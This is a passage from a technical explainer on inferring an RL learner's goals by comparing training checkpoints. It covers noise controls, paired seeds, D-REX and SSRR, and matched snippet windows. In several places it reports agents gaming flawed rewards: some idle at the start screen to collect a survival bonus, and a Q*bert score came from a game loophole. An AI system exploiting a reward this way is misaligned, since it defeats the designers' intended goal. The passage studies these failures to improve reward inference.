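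The environment can also be random. The robot may start in a different room each time, or a game may hold each action for a varying number of frames. Random starts leave the learner in full control of its actions, but everything after the start can still be deterministic. Their effect also depends on the task. For example, waiting a random number of steps at the start makes no difference in the Atari game Freeway.

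### Running both checkpoints under the same noise

1. Switch off the exploration noise that training used.
2. Remove the policy's own randomness by always taking its greedy choice.
3. Choose one kind of outside noise and one level, and apply it to both checkpoints.
4. For each episode, draw the start state and the noise in advance. For random actions, this means a list of the steps on which to override the policy and the action to use on each.
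5. Run both checkpoints with the same start state and the same list.
6. Infer the reward from pairs of trajectories that share a list, and repeat at several noise levels.

Step 2 matters because adding equal outside noise doesn't cancel unequal randomness inside the policies. Suppose the observer lets the early checkpoint and learner S sample at temperature 1 and overrides both with a random action 10% of the time. The apparent rewards of A, B and C are then 1.49, 0.59 and 0, compared with 2, 1 and 0 without the overrides, so the noise shrinks the false reward without removing it. For the robot whose bell curve of actions narrowed from width 1 to 0.5, adding Gaussian noise of width 1 to both checkpoints shrinks the false penalty from $-1.5\,(a-\mu)^2$ to $-0.15\,(a-\mu)^2$.

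With greedy choice and the same noise, S and the early checkpoint behave identically, so the apparent reward is zero. For learner P at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the apparent rewards are −4.06 for A, 4.06 for B and 0 for C. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, they are −1.39, 1.39 and 0. Adding noise to greedy choice makes the rewards finite, but their size depends on the observer's choice of $\varepsilon$ and does not measure how much P's preferences changed.

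The same steps applied to a bell-curve robot give both checkpoints a width of $\sigma$. If the average action moved from $\mu_E$ to $\mu_L$, the apparent reward is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\mu_L-\mu_E}{\sigma^2}\,a$$

It rises in the direction the average moved and is zero if only the width changed. In both examples, the two checkpoints have equal action entropy in every state, so this control also matches entropy state by state. As in any greedy comparison, changes among actions ranked below the top one do not show up.

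#### What switching off the noise can change

A learner that trained under noise may have learned to allow for it, for instance by staying away from edges. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, study the common practice of training a policy with noise and then using it without. They prove that switching off noise on the actions changes the expected return by at most

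$$L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

where $d$ is the number of action dimensions and $L$ measures how strongly the return responds to small changes in the actions. If the early checkpoint trained at a $\sigma$ of 1 and the late one at 0.5, the bound is twice as large for the early checkpoint. The bound requires the return to change smoothly with the actions, so it offers little reassurance near a cliff. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tested the effect in practice. With noise on the actions, the gap between noisy and noise-free results grew with $\sigma$.

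Removing all randomness can also stop a policy from working. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports that Atari policies that occasionally take a random action tend to do better than fully greedy ones. A small amount of added noise is therefore often a better baseline than none.

#### Reusing random seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of draws. Reusing seeds reduces the role of luck in the comparison. Let $Y_E$ and $Y_L$ be the early and late results on one seed, such as the distance the robot travels. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over $n$ seeds as

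$$\mathrm{Var}_{paired} = \mathrm{Var}_{independent} - \frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_E, Y_L)$$

If both results have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$, pairing has the same effect on precision as multiplying the number of runs by $1/(1-\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.9, 44 paired runs are as informative as 440 independent ones. A negative correlation makes the estimate less precise than it would be with independent runs.

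Sharma tested this on a simulated economy in which a government learns a tax policy, with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired analysis gave a 95% interval from a fall of 0.052 to a fall of 0.027. Treating the runs as independent gave an interval from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, which would have left the direction of the effect uncertain.

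These seeds also controlled training, and Sharma suggests that runs with the same seed tended to settle on similar tax policies. The seeds in a checkpoint comparison control only the new episodes, so the correlation could be much lower. The observer can measure the correlation on a few seeds before relying on it.

If two checkpoints start from the same seed but one makes an extra draw from the generator, the two runs receive different noise from then on. Drawing all the random numbers in advance and using the same list for both runs avoids this. For language models, *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes a similar method, in which different models generate their responses from the same source of randomness.

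Pairing suits T-REX because T-REX's training update depends on the difference between two trajectories' feature totals, so any effect the shared noise has equally on both cancels out. But pairing only reduces chance variation and cannot correct for one checkpoint having more noise than the other.

### D-REX changes the noise and keeps the policy

An observer fixes the noise to see how the policy changed. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), from Brown, Goo and Niekum's *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), instead runs a single policy at several noise levels. It ranks the trajectories by noise level alone and infers a reward from the ranking.

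The method first applies behavioural cloning to a few unranked demonstrations, training a network to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. It then runs the cloned policy at different noise levels $\varepsilon$ and ranks each trajectory above those generated with more noise. T-REX infers a reward from the ranking, and PPO trains a new policy on that reward. Brown and colleagues assume that the clone is better than random behaviour and that more noise makes it worse.

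The researchers tested D-REX on two simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo and on seven Atari games. Partly trained PPO agents provided the demonstrations, one 1,000-step trajectory for each robot and ten trajectories for each game. The robot experiments used 20 evenly spaced noise levels from 0 up to but not including 1, with five runs at each. The game experiments used five levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), with 20 runs at each. Both designs produce 100 trajectories.

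The table shows average true scores. The D-REX figures are the best of three training runs, each averaged over 20 trials.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,072.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | −115.9 | 972.9 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216.0 | 1,268.6 | 7,220.0 |
| Breakout | 59.0 | 29.8 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 134.0 | 83.4 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 14.0 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
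| Q\*bert | 850.0 | 1,013.8 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 720.0 | 530.0 | 801.0 |
| Space Invaders | 930.0 | 426.5 | 1,122.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, all except Pong. The reported scores are the best of three runs, which makes D-REX look better than it typically performs, and Hopper's score had a standard deviation of 1,574 across trials. The Q\*bert score came from a known loophole in the game. Still, most of the gains are too large to dismiss. Brown and colleagues also found that D-REX did better than a plain reward for staying alive in every game but Pong.

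With the ranking alone, the reward inferred for Atari games often included a small bonus for merely existing, and some agents stayed at the start screen to collect it. To prevent this, the researchers added four runs of 500 steps in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below all the others. They also found that most games needed some noise even at the lowest noise level, because a deterministic clone would get stuck. In Breakout, for example, the clone could fail to launch a new ball after losing one.

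#### What noise can and cannot reveal

These results show that the noise level can provide information about a goal, because noise disrupts whatever a policy does on purpose. Features that are common at low noise and rare at high noise are probably ones the demonstrator was pursuing, while those equally common at every level probably don't matter. So a fall in a learner's noise, though a nuisance, can also help show what the policy is good at.

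The clone's policy never changed, but T-REX still produced a reward. If a learner's exploration noise falls from 1 to 0.02 while its policy stays the same, ranking its recordings by age produces the same kind of data that D-REX creates on purpose. The observer would infer a reward and could even train a good policy on it, even though the learner had made no progress.

As in Jacq and colleagues' test with interpolated policies, the inferred reward was useful because the underlying policy already suited the true reward. If a robot had a fixed habit of turning left, the method would infer a reward for turning left. Noise ranking shows what a policy does more reliably than chance, but not whether the learner's training favoured that behaviour. Comparing checkpoints under equal noise is a way to address that question.

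A more recent method, *PROF* (2025), also uses noise to create worse examples. It chooses between candidate reward functions by checking how often they score noisy copies of expert trajectories below the originals. It leaves the final step of each copy unchanged, because noise there could turn a success into a failure or the reverse. This suggests that in a checkpoint comparison the timing of the noise can matter as much as its amount, which is another reason to give both checkpoints the same list.

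### Equal noise does not cost both checkpoints equally

Brown and colleagues derive how often a noisy policy makes a mistake. They assume that each state has one best action, that the policy picks it with the same probability $\beta$ in every state, and that the states are independent of each other. With noise level $\varepsilon$, there are two ways to make a mistake:

- If the policy would have picked the best action, a mistake requires a random action that differs from it. The probability is $\varepsilon(|A|-1)/|A|$.
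- If the policy would have picked a worse action, the result is a mistake unless a random action happens to be the best one. The probability is $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon(|A|-1)/|A|$.

Weighting these probabilities by $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ gives

$$p = (1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}$$

With many actions, the last fraction is close to 1 and the error rate simplifies to

$$p \approx 1-\beta(1-\varepsilon)$$

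Suppose an early checkpoint has a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a late one has a $\beta$ of 0.9. The table shows their error rates.

| Noise level $\varepsilon$ | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The gap between the checkpoints' error rates is exactly $(\beta_L-\beta_E)(1-\varepsilon)$ for any number of actions. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.5 adds 0.225 to the early checkpoint's error rate and 0.405 to the late one's. The better policy loses more because it has more correct choices for noise to replace. An observer who tests at high noise will therefore underestimate the change in the policy, so low noise is the better default.

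The table also shows that unequal noise can be misleading, because a drop in noise alone can reduce the error rate more than a real improvement in the policy does. If the late checkpoint's policy had been in place throughout and noise had fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, the error rate would have fallen by 0.405. A real improvement in $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.9, with noise held at 0.05, reduces it by 0.38.

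Brown and colleagues report that reward learning in D-REX was more stable when they discarded pairs of snippets with noise levels less than 0.3 apart. The formula may also help explain why. In the robot experiments, neighbouring noise levels are 0.05 apart. With a $\beta$ of 0.9, this makes an expected difference of only about two mistakes in a 50-step snippet. At medium noise, the difference between two snippets varies by about five mistakes from chance alone, so many such pairs would be in the wrong order. At 0.3 apart, the expected difference is between 13 and 14 mistakes.

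#### When mistakes build on each other

In a real task, one mistake can lead to others, because it takes the robot to states where its policy works less well. Brown and colleagues address this with a bound from earlier work on imitation. If an episode has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, the total cost of a noisy clone with error rate $p$ exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2p$. They present this as proof that the gap grows with noise, but an upper limit can grow while the gap does not. The limit is also very loose. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.145 gives a limit of 145,000, although the total cost can't exceed 1,000. Their measurements support the claim better, because performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

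How well a policy recovers from mistakes can matter more than how many it makes. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* tested this with the Brute, an algorithm that memorises successful action sequences and largely ignores the screen. In the game Asterix, without noise, the Brute scored 6,909 points and DQN, a standard learning algorithm that responds to the screen, scored 3,501. Sticky actions, which added the same noise to both, reversed their order by reducing the Brute's score to 308 and DQN's only to 3,123.

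If a late checkpoint has memorised a route, it might do worse than an early one under equal noise, and a ranking by age would then put the worse behaviour on top. Noise doesn't always reverse a ranking, though. In *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning research, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead. Comparing the checkpoints at several noise levels, including a very low one, shows whether noise changes their order.

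### Noise-performance curves

The error rate rises in a straight line with $\varepsilon$, but performance often doesn't fall in one. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, measured the relationship in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks, using agents from three reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained each agent fully and then replaced a growing share of its actions with random ones. A curve with four parameters described the results well:

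$$\text{performance}(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\eta-x_0))} + y_0$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise level, corresponding to $\varepsilon$. The parameter $c$ sets the height of the curve, $y_0$ shifts it up or down, $x_0$ is the noise level at its midpoint, and $k$ sets its steepness. A negative $k$ makes performance fall as noise rises, giving an S-shaped curve that is flat at each end and steep in between.

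The S-shaped curve fit with an average $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 means the curve explains all the variation. Under what Chen and colleagues take to be D-REX's assumption, the average was 0.812. The Atari results are weak evidence for the S shape, because they cover only five noise levels, and a curve with four adjustable parameters can pass close to almost any five points that fall steadily. The MuJoCo tasks are a better test because they use 20 levels each.

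#### The objection to D-REX

Chen and colleagues argue that D-REX ignores how much noise levels differ and uses only their order. Take three trajectories with increasing noise and predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. If $r_1$ and $r_3$ are fixed, the part of the T-REX model that depends on $r_2$ is the product of two probabilities,

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}} = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_1+r_3-r_2}}$$

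The loss is lowest when this product is highest, which happens when the last two terms of the denominator are equal. Then $r_2=(r_1+r_3)/2$, so the middle trajectory gets the average of the other two returns whether its noise level is 1% or 50%.

The returns come from a network that scores individual states, so training cannot set each return freely, as the argument assumes it can. A trajectory with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as one with none, so the network will tend to give the two similar returns. D-REX's robot experiments also discarded pairs with similar noise levels, which would remove the comparison between 0% and 1%. The weakness in the loss is real, but it does not necessarily cause an error of that size in the reward.

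Chen and colleagues' alternative, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), first fits the S-shaped curve, then trains the reward network to make each trajectory's predicted return match the curve at that trajectory's noise level. The true returns are unknown, so SSRR fits the curve to estimates from a preliminary reward. This reward comes from their Noisy-AIRL method, which trains a reward and a policy together while adding noise to the policy.

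The table shows the correlation between inferred and true rewards, averaged over five data sets. Both methods used the same noisy trajectories in each comparison.

| Robot | D-REX, cloned policy | SSRR, cloned policy | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL policy | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

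With trajectories from a cloned policy, as in the original D-REX, the two methods perform about equally, and both fail on Hopper. SSRR has a clear advantage with the Noisy-AIRL trajectories. Fitting a curve helps, but much of the improvement depends on the policy and on the preliminary reward used to fit the curve.

### Estimating how much of the gap noise could produce

A noise-performance curve can still help when only recordings of the early checkpoint exist, if the observer can run the late checkpoint and knows how much noise the early recordings contained. The following method extends Chen and colleagues' curves, but they did not test it.

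1. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as distance travelled or the total inferred reward.
2. Run the late checkpoint at many noise levels and fit a curve to its results.
3. Read off the late checkpoint's result at its own recorded noise level and at the early one's. The difference is the gap that noise alone could produce.
4. Compare the early recordings with the late checkpoint at the early noise level. Any difference that remains needs another explanation.

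The error rates from earlier provide an example. Suppose the early checkpoint, with a $\beta$ of 0.5, ran at a noise level of 0.5, and the late one, with a $\beta$ of 0.9, ran at 0.05. Their error rates are 0.75 and 0.145, a gap of 0.605. Raising the late checkpoint's noise level to 0.5 would raise its error rate to 0.55. The difference in noise could therefore account for 0.405 of the gap, or 67%, which leaves 0.20 for the change in policy.

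That split depends on which checkpoint's noise the observer varies. If the observer can also run the early checkpoint, lowering its noise to 0.05 reduces its error rate from 0.75 to 0.525, so noise accounts for only 0.225, or 37%, of the gap. The two figures differ because noise raises the better policy's error rate more, so the effects of noise and policy aren't additive. Both figures are correct, and the observer should report both where possible.

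When performance follows an S-shaped curve as noise changes, the effect of a given reduction in noise depends on the starting level. For example, if the late checkpoint's curve has $c=100$, $k=-10$, $x_0=0.3$ and $y_0=0$, reducing the noise from 0.3 to 0.2 raises performance from 50 to 73, but reducing it from 0.7 to 0.6 raises it only from 2 to 5. A small fall in noise on the steep part of the curve can therefore look like substantial progress. The curve depends on both the task and the policy, so the observer can't use another learner's curve.

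If the early results lie on the late checkpoint's curve, extra noise is enough to explain the difference in that measure, but the policies may still differ. By the formula above, the late checkpoint with a noise level of 0.44 makes as many mistakes as the early one without noise. But the late checkpoint's mistakes would be scattered at random, while the early one might make the same wrong turn every time. Repeating the comparison with several measures, such as how often the robot enters each room, can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in the total number of mistakes.

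## Ranking snippets taken from the same time window

Temperature, entropy and noise controls affect how two checkpoints choose actions, but a ranking also depends on which parts of their episodes the observer compares. If the late checkpoint's snippets tend to come from later in the episode, a reward model can order the pairs correctly just by learning how much time has passed. Taking both snippets from the same time window removes this clue. No published method appears to match windows when comparing checkpoints, so the calculations and recommendations below are derived from the sampling rules of existing methods.

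### Why reward models use snippets

Brown and colleagues had only 12 trajectories for each Atari game, enough to form 66 pairs. To get more training data, they cut 6,000 pairs of snippets from these trajectories in every game except Enduro. Short clips also suit human judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents from people's choices between clips of one to two seconds. People compared clips nearly as fast as single states, and the clip comparisons were much more helpful for learning.

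Cutting both snippets to the same length also removes episode length as a confound. If a reward model gives every state the same positive reward $c$, a 1,000-step episode has a higher predicted return than a 200-step one. Two 50-step snippets both have a predicted return of $50c$, so the constant no longer affects the ranking.

Researchers have used several rules for cutting snippets.

| Experiment | Length | Start times |
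|---|---|---|
| T-REX, robots | 50 steps | Random |
| T-REX, Atari except Enduro | 50 to 100 observations | Better run's snippet starts no earlier |
| T-REX, Enduro | Thinned-out whole trajectories | Within the first few frames |
| D-REX, robots | Up to 50 steps | No stated restriction |
| D-REX, Atari | 50 to 200 frames | Less noisy run's snippet starts no earlier |
| SSRR, robots | 50 to 500 steps | No pairs, as each snippet has its own target |

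Enduro was an exception in T-REX because policies trained with short snippets scored no points. Brown and colleagues instead used 2,000 pairs of whole trajectories, dropping up to five frames from the start and keeping only every third to sixth frame. This thinning doesn't remove a large difference in length, since an episode of 1,000 frames is still longer after the heaviest thinning than one of 200 frames after the lightest.

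SSRR doesn't need to pair start times. Chen and colleagues give each snippet a share of its trajectory's estimated performance in proportion to its length, so the target for a 100-step snippet from a 1,000-step run is a tenth of that estimate, wherever the snippet starts. This assumes that performance builds up evenly over the run, which is unlikely if a robot spends most of the episode searching and delivers its parcel at the end.

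### The one-sided rule in T-REX

For a pair of Atari trajectories with $\tau_j$ ranked above $\tau_i$, Brown and colleagues first draw a random snippet from the worse trajectory, $\tau_i$. They then draw a snippet of equal length from $\tau_j$. If the two snippets start at times $t_i$ and $t_j$, the rule is

$$t_i \le t_j$$

For example, if the worse run's snippet starts at step 120, the better run's must start at step 120 or later.

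They report that this worked better than pairing snippets at random, and suggest two likely reasons. The rule excludes pairs in which the snippet from the better run comes from an earlier point in the game than the snippet from the worse run. In Breakout, such a pair could rank an untouched wall of bricks above a half-demolished one. The rule also encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

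Both reasons make sense for someone who wants a good Atari policy, because getting further in a game usually means scoring more. But the second is risky for an observer who wants to know what a learner is pursuing, because the rule makes later game time part of what "better" means, even if the learner has no interest in getting further. Matched windows, with $t_i = t_j$, exclude the same misleading pairs without adding this assumption. Brown and colleagues compare their rule only with random pairing, so their result does not show that the rule is better than matching.

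### How well a clock can predict the ranking

Suppose early episodes last 200 steps, late episodes last 1,000, and the observer cuts 50-step snippets. An early snippet can start at any step from 0 to 150, and a late one at any step from 0 to 950. The table shows how often a reward that depends only on the time step, and is always higher for the snippet that starts later in its episode, agrees with a ranking by checkpoint age. It leaves out ties under the one-sided rule and counts them as agreeing half the time under matching.

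| Start times | Episodes of 200 and 1,000 steps | Both 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 92% | 50% |
| One-sided rule | 100% | 100% |
| Matched | 50% | 50% |

Under the one-sided rule, the snippets' timesteps can predict their ranking even if the two episodes are the same length. With two 1,000-step episodes and uniform draws, the better run's snippet starts about 240 steps later on average. Under random pairing, timesteps can predict the ranking only if the episodes differ in length.

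T-REX's time-ordered robot experiment paired snippets at random and used a 1,000-step trajectory from every checkpoint. Ranking snippets by elapsed time alone would therefore have been right about half the time, unless some robots fell and restarted within a trajectory. Elapsed time is a more serious concern in the Atari experiments.

Because some snippet pairs are ranked in the wrong order, even a reward for the learner's real goal won't fit the whole ranking. If it matches the ranking on only 80% of pairs, and a reward that just tracks time matches on 92%, training will favour the one that tracks time. Held-out pairs ranked by the same rule won't expose this problem, so a better check is to measure accuracy on held-out pairs with matched start times. If accuracy drops from 92% to nearly 50%, the reward was mostly tracking time.

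The log-ratio formula from the door example shows what reward an observer would infer if the snippets differed only in their start times. With random pairing, a late snippet is 6.3 times less likely than an early one to start at any given step up to 150, which gives each of those start times an apparent reward of $-\ln 6.3$, or −1.84. Only late snippets start after step 150, so the apparent reward for those start times grows without limit. The observer would conclude that the learner is trying to get past step 150. With matched start times, the log-ratio is zero everywhere.

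The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If an episode ends when the robot delivers its parcel, episodes might last 1,000 steps early in training and 200 late in training. Random pairing would then make earlier times within an episode look better, while the one-sided rule would still make later times look better on the same recordings.

In the example, matching start times limits the observer to the first 151 of the late checkpoint's 951 possible start times and discards the other 84%. If the late robot learned a behavior that appears only after step 200, the comparison won't show it.

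### Signs of elapsed time in game rewards

A reward network can learn elapsed time only if something in the state reveals it. Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of remaining lives in every Atari game so that the network could not simply read the score. They also hid other displays, including the sector number in Beam Rider, the car's position in Enduro, and the oxygen meter in Seaquest. Many of these displays change as the game goes on, so hiding them also removed some of the cues to elapsed time.

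The rest of the screen can still show how far a game has progressed. Brown and colleagues searched for the screens that T-REX rewarded most and least. In Space Invaders, the lowest reward went to the start of the game, with every alien alive. In Breakout, it went to a screen with no bricks destroyed. In Q\*bert, the highest reward went to a screen from the second level. Destroying bricks and aliens earns points, so these rewards may reflect success, elapsed time or both.

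D-REX used the same one-sided rule for Atari, and in Enduro its network gave the highest reward to a change of lighting as the car entered a new section of the track. A slower car would presumably reach that section eventually too. Matched windows would make the lighting a less useful clue, though this example doesn't prove that the network learned to track elapsed time.

### Rewards for staying alive

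One drawback of snippets of equal length is that they leave the overall level of the reward undetermined. Adding 1 to the reward of every state raises the returns of two 50-step snippets by 50 each, so the predicted probability of the ranking stays the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift their rewards to an average of zero.

The reward's level is harmless if every episode has the same length. If the agent can end or prolong an episode, however, a positive level favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. This may help explain why T-REX's learned reward favoured longer games of Pong. The network mostly attended to the ball and paddles, which are a poor guide to elapsed time, but an arbitrary positive reward per frame would still give longer games higher predicted returns.

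*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning, isolates this bias. In two of its tasks, an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the best policy is to prolong the episode in the first and end it early in the second. A method that always favours long episodes does well on the first task and badly on the second, while one that always favours short episodes does the reverse. Running both tasks shows whether a good score comes from inferring the reward or from a bias that suits the task.

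The bias also affects practical methods. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested generative adversarial imitation learning with positive, negative and neutral rewards. With positive rewards, the agents failed every task and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where an episode could end only through success. In GoToDoor, where an episode can end in several ways, negative rewards produced shorter episodes than neutral rewards but fewer successes.

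#### The +1-per-step baseline

For Atari, both T-REX and D-REX pass the network's output through a sigmoid before training a policy on it. This keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so the agent always gets some reward for staying alive. To test whether this alone could explain D-REX's results, Brown and colleagues trained agents on a reward of +1 for every step. The table shows average true scores.

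| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220.0 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.85 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.75 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801.0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

The +1 reward contains no information about the demonstrations, yet agents trained on it outscored the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, reaching about three quarters of D-REX's score. In Beam Rider and Q\*bert, they trailed D-REX by less than one standard deviation of its scores. A high score in these games is therefore weak evidence that a method has inferred the right goal.

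Enduro and Seaquest are more informative because a player can make an episode last arbitrarily long by doing nothing, so a reward for survival gives no reason to play. D-REX learned to play both games, which shows that its reward contained more than a survival bonus. Tasks in which survival and success require different behaviour are also the best tests for an observer of a learner.

D-REX still needed the do-nothing runs that Brown and colleagues ranked below all others to avoid this bonus. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) reports the same weakness in a related method, which infers a range of plausible rewards instead of one. In one game, a policy that never acted received a very high predicted return, even by a cautious estimate, although it scored no points. Adding one ranked demonstration of doing nothing for 3,000 steps fixed the problem.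 The fix requires the observer to know that doing nothing is bad, which may not be true of an unfamiliar learner.

Simulated robots can have the same problem. Chen and colleagues point out that if an episode ends when a robot falls into an unhealthy state, its total reward is almost proportional to the episode's length. Any positive constant reward would then correlate almost perfectly with the true one. A Hopper rewarded only for staying alive would even learn to hop forward, because it can't stand still or hop backwards. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues turned off early termination for Hopper and Ant.

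### Matching by clock time, stage or starting state

Two snippets can start at the same step but at very different points in the task. At step 100, the early delivery robot might still be looking for its first parcel while the late one is carrying its third. An observer can therefore match snippets by something other than their starting step.

| Matched by | What the observer needs | What can still differ |
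|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Step numbers | How far each checkpoint has got |
| Stage of the task | A definition of the stages | How long each checkpoint took to get there |
| Starting state | A way to restart from a saved state | How familiar each checkpoint is with the state |

Matching by clock time requires the least knowledge of the task. The observer picks one start time for both runs, early enough that each has at least a full snippet left. But if the late checkpoint works faster, its snippets come from more advanced stages of the task, and the inferred reward may simply favour those stages.

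Matching by stage avoids this by comparing snippets from the same room or game level, or after the same number of delivered parcels. A faster learner can still show its speed, because it gets more done in 50 steps. However, the observer has to define the stages, and this choice affects the result. If the learner's goal is to reach the second level, comparing snippets within each level hides most of the evidence for that goal.

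Matching by starting state is the strictest of the three. The observer restores a saved state and runs each checkpoint from there. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, use a similar procedure to train an imitator that does at least as well as its demonstrations on every measure of cost. They note that the imitator and the demonstrator may share very few states apart from the first, so they start the imitator from a random state in a demonstration and compare its behaviour with the demonstrator's from that state onwards.

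For two checkpoints, the observer can take half the starting states from early runs and half from late ones. The observer should keep the results for each half separate, because a checkpoint may behave oddly in situations it rarely reaches on its own. Restoring an exact state is easy in many simulators but often impossible with a real robot. Christiano and colleagues do not assume that they can reset their agents to arbitrary states, so their clips usually start in different ones. They acknowledge that this makes the human comparisons harder to interpret. A person comparing clips can at least allow for one robot's better starting position, which is impossible when the clips are ranked by checkpoint age.

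How researchers align snippets can affect the outcome, though the evidence is limited. Shah and colleagues compared fixed alignments with ones chosen by optimisation in five simulated tasks, and the fixed version had the higher average return in all five. In a walking task, for example, it averaged 1,861 against 1,446, with a spread of over 400 for both versions. The study did not test whether either version learned elapsed time.

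### Runs that end before the window

A late time window contains only the runs that lasted long enough to reach it. Suppose the robot starts half its runs in an easy room and half in a hard one, and never moves between them. In the hard room, the early checkpoint always crashes between steps 100 and 200. The late checkpoint doesn't crash in either room. After step 200, every snippet from the early checkpoint comes from the easy room, while half the snippets from the late checkpoint come from the hard one. The reward model will therefore give the hard room a high reward, even though the robot didn't choose which room to start in.

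Comparing only runs that started in the same room removes the false reward. But in a window after step 200, it leaves only pairs from the easy room, so the observer misses the late checkpoint's improvement in the hard room. A window before step 100, when no run has ended, includes runs from both rooms.

Survivor selection can also make a real change look smaller. Suppose the robot chooses one of two gaits at the start of each run. It has a 0.1% chance of falling on each step with the careful gait and a 1% chance with the reckless one. The early checkpoint chooses the careful gait in 50% of runs and the late one in 90%, a difference of 40 percentage points. By step 200, many reckless runs have ended in a fall. The careful gait accounts for 86% of the surviving early runs and 98% of the surviving late ones, a difference of only 12 points.

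In this case, the log-ratio is still 2.2 higher for the careful gait than for the reckless one, as it is at the start. Falls remove the same fraction of each gait's runs from both checkpoints, so their effect cancels. But only 1.3% of late runs are reckless and still going at step 200, so the observer needs far more data for a reliable estimate. It helps to report the share of runs that reach each window, which here is 48% for the early checkpoint and 75% for the late one.

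Another option is to stop episodes from ending early. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks because the conditions for ending an episode can reveal information about the goal. Without early endings, every run reaches every window, so there is no survivor selection. But the later windows may then fill up with robots lying on the ground. Jacq and colleagues suspected that this had misled their observer of Hopper.

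### Why matched windows need another control

Taking snippets from the same time window does not equalize randomness. When the early checkpoint and learner S face the same choice at the same step, S still picks A more often, and the apparent rewards of A, B and C are still 2, 1 and 0, even if both start from exactly the same state. The observer must also match their entropy, or have both choose greedily and add equal outside noise.

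A drop in randomness can by itself create the difference in episode length. Suppose the policy never changes and only random actions can end an episode, each with a 10% chance. If 5% of actions are random, each step has a 0.5% chance of ending the episode, and episodes last 200 steps on average. If 1% of actions are random, episodes last 1,000 steps on average. These are the lengths in the clock example, so a drop in randomness alone could make elapsed time a good predictor of a checkpoint's age.

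The order of the steps therefore matters:

1. Choose a control for randomness and generate new runs from both checkpoints, using the same start states.
2. Check how long the new runs last, since the control may have changed this.
3. For each pair of runs, draw one start time that leaves room for a full snippet in both, and use it for both.
4. Infer the reward separately for an early and a later window, and note how many runs reach each.
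5. If possible, repeat the comparison from shared starting states.

If both checkpoints in the last example had 5% noise, episodes from each would average 200 steps. The observer could then match windows without systematically discarding most of the late checkpoint's behaviour.

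## Testing the controls on learners whose training signal is known

A control that works in a three-action example may fail on a real learner. To check, a tester can run the whole inference, from sampling to inferred reward, on learners whose training signal is already known. Most of these should be placebo learners, whose training signal is not the reward under test, so any goal the method infers is a false alarm. The five tests below are a proposal. Researchers have already trained several of these learners, but for studies of reasoning rather than reward inference.

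| Learner | Sound result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy with falling temperature | No reward | A reward for its existing favourites |
| Model trained only to be more certain | No task goal | A reward for correct answers |
| Learner given random rewards | No goal that recurs across training runs | The same goal in run after run |
| Learner given a known reward | That reward, up to scale and shaping | No reward, or a different one |
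| Real checkpoints in shuffled order | No reward on average | Rewards as strong as in the true order |

### A frozen policy with falling temperature

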